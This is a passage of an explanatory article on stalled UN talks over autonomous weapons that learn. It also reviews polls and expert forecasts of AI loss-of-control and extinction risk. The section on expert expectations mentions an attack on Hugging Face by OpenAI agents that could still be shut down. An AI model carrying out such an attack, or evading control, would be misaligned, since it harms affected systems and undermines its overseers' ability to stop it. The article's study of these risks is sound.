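Russia disagrees. It said at a September meeting that international law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). It wants each state to decide for itself how humans should control the weapons, and it expects the weapons to reduce harm.

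The United States was less blunt, asking for more work on how the existing rules apply, including when and how states should review a weapon that has changed. It also wants states to voluntarily share how they comply. According to the Just Security article, the United States opposes a legal duty of "meaningful human control" because the phrase means different things to different states.

There is a practical argument for this position, beyond a wish to be left alone. Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The 1907 convention on mines shows how easily that can happen. But existing law leaves each army to judge its own weapons, often using evidence it keeps secret. The countries most exposed to a stray weapon may have no way to check that judgement, so they have good reason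 to want common tests and limits even if the law itself is already adequate.

### How "predictability" left the text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including all the major military powers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, the expert group drafted elements for a possible agreement, and its successive drafts show how far states are from agreeing on learning weapons.

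By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed on a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The July 2026 draft kept this ban and, according to the ICRC's working paper, also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC considered both provisions essential.

When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he said some delegations had objected that these four terms have no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict. He kept the terms but added an explanation of what they required, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had already dropped a separate paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other matters.

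The group adopted its report late the next day, without the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. A week later, Brazil told the United Nations meeting that the report also failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France said that legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters also still needed work.

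Both subjects are central to learning weapons. The adopted report calls for control and human judgement, and for measures that let people understand a weapon's expected effects. But a state could argue that its learning weapon meets these general requirements, and other states would have no specific rule to cite against it. According to the United Nations transcript from the final day, Türkiye said it did not accept the text as creating any new obligations.

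The ban on indiscriminate weapons is older than the talks, so the deletions did not make unpredictable weapons lawful. But states failed to write down what the ban means for a weapon that learns after activation.

### Two more years in Geneva

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW's review conference in November to open formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

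The conference instead told the expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". According to Anews, the group is supposed to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

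The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because after a decade of discussion the experts have a mandate to draft an instrument, but the states that would have to change their behaviour most can still prevent it from binding them.

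In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews, but a state can vote for negotiations and still resist particular rules. The General Assembly could start talks that do not require consensus. A majority of CCW parties can also call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, according to Just Security, and by September 70 of the 128 parties already supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. The largest military powers would probably not join a treaty negotiated in either of these ways.

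### What the public thinks

In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Roughly three in five were opposed and one in five were in favour, though in India supporters outnumbered opponents. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned the poll. Beforehand, Ipsos told respondents that the weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention and that the United Nations was reviewing their strategic, legal and moral implications, but it did not mention any possible benefits.

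In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how much such context matters to Americans. Support for the weapons rose significantly when he told respondents that other countries or armed groups were developing them. He concluded that much of the opposition depends on the circumstances. Polls like Ipsos's therefore show that many people dislike the idea in general, but they don't show what people would accept if they thought their own soldiers would die without the weapons. Neither Horowitz nor Ipsos asked about stray weapons in neutral countries.

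### What experts expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, recorded wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. It concluded that AI systems at the time could not yet cause loss of control in the strict sense. The attack on Hugging Face five months later did not refute this, since OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

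Bengio's group also describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may happen first. Under the break-even rule, waiting makes sense only if the evidence is likely to arrive while *L* is still small.

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected 2,778 responses in 2023 from people who had published at leading conferences. Only about 15% of those invited took part. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%.

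The second outcome is only one of the ways the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers were probably giving rough impressions, and mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. It would be a mistake to put either number into a formula as if someone had measured it. Still, the answers show that many people in the field do not consider the risk negligible.

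In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasts about the future of humanity from 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Those forecasts can't be checked yet, but the participants also estimated the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

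Both groups had therefore badly underestimated one kind of progress, and the people with the best general record did worse. That is a reason to distrust confident claims that a particular ability is many years away. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a system can be very good at mathematics without escaping human control, and the institute found little relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much they worried about extinction. The tournament's questions about 2030 will allow a somewhat longer test.
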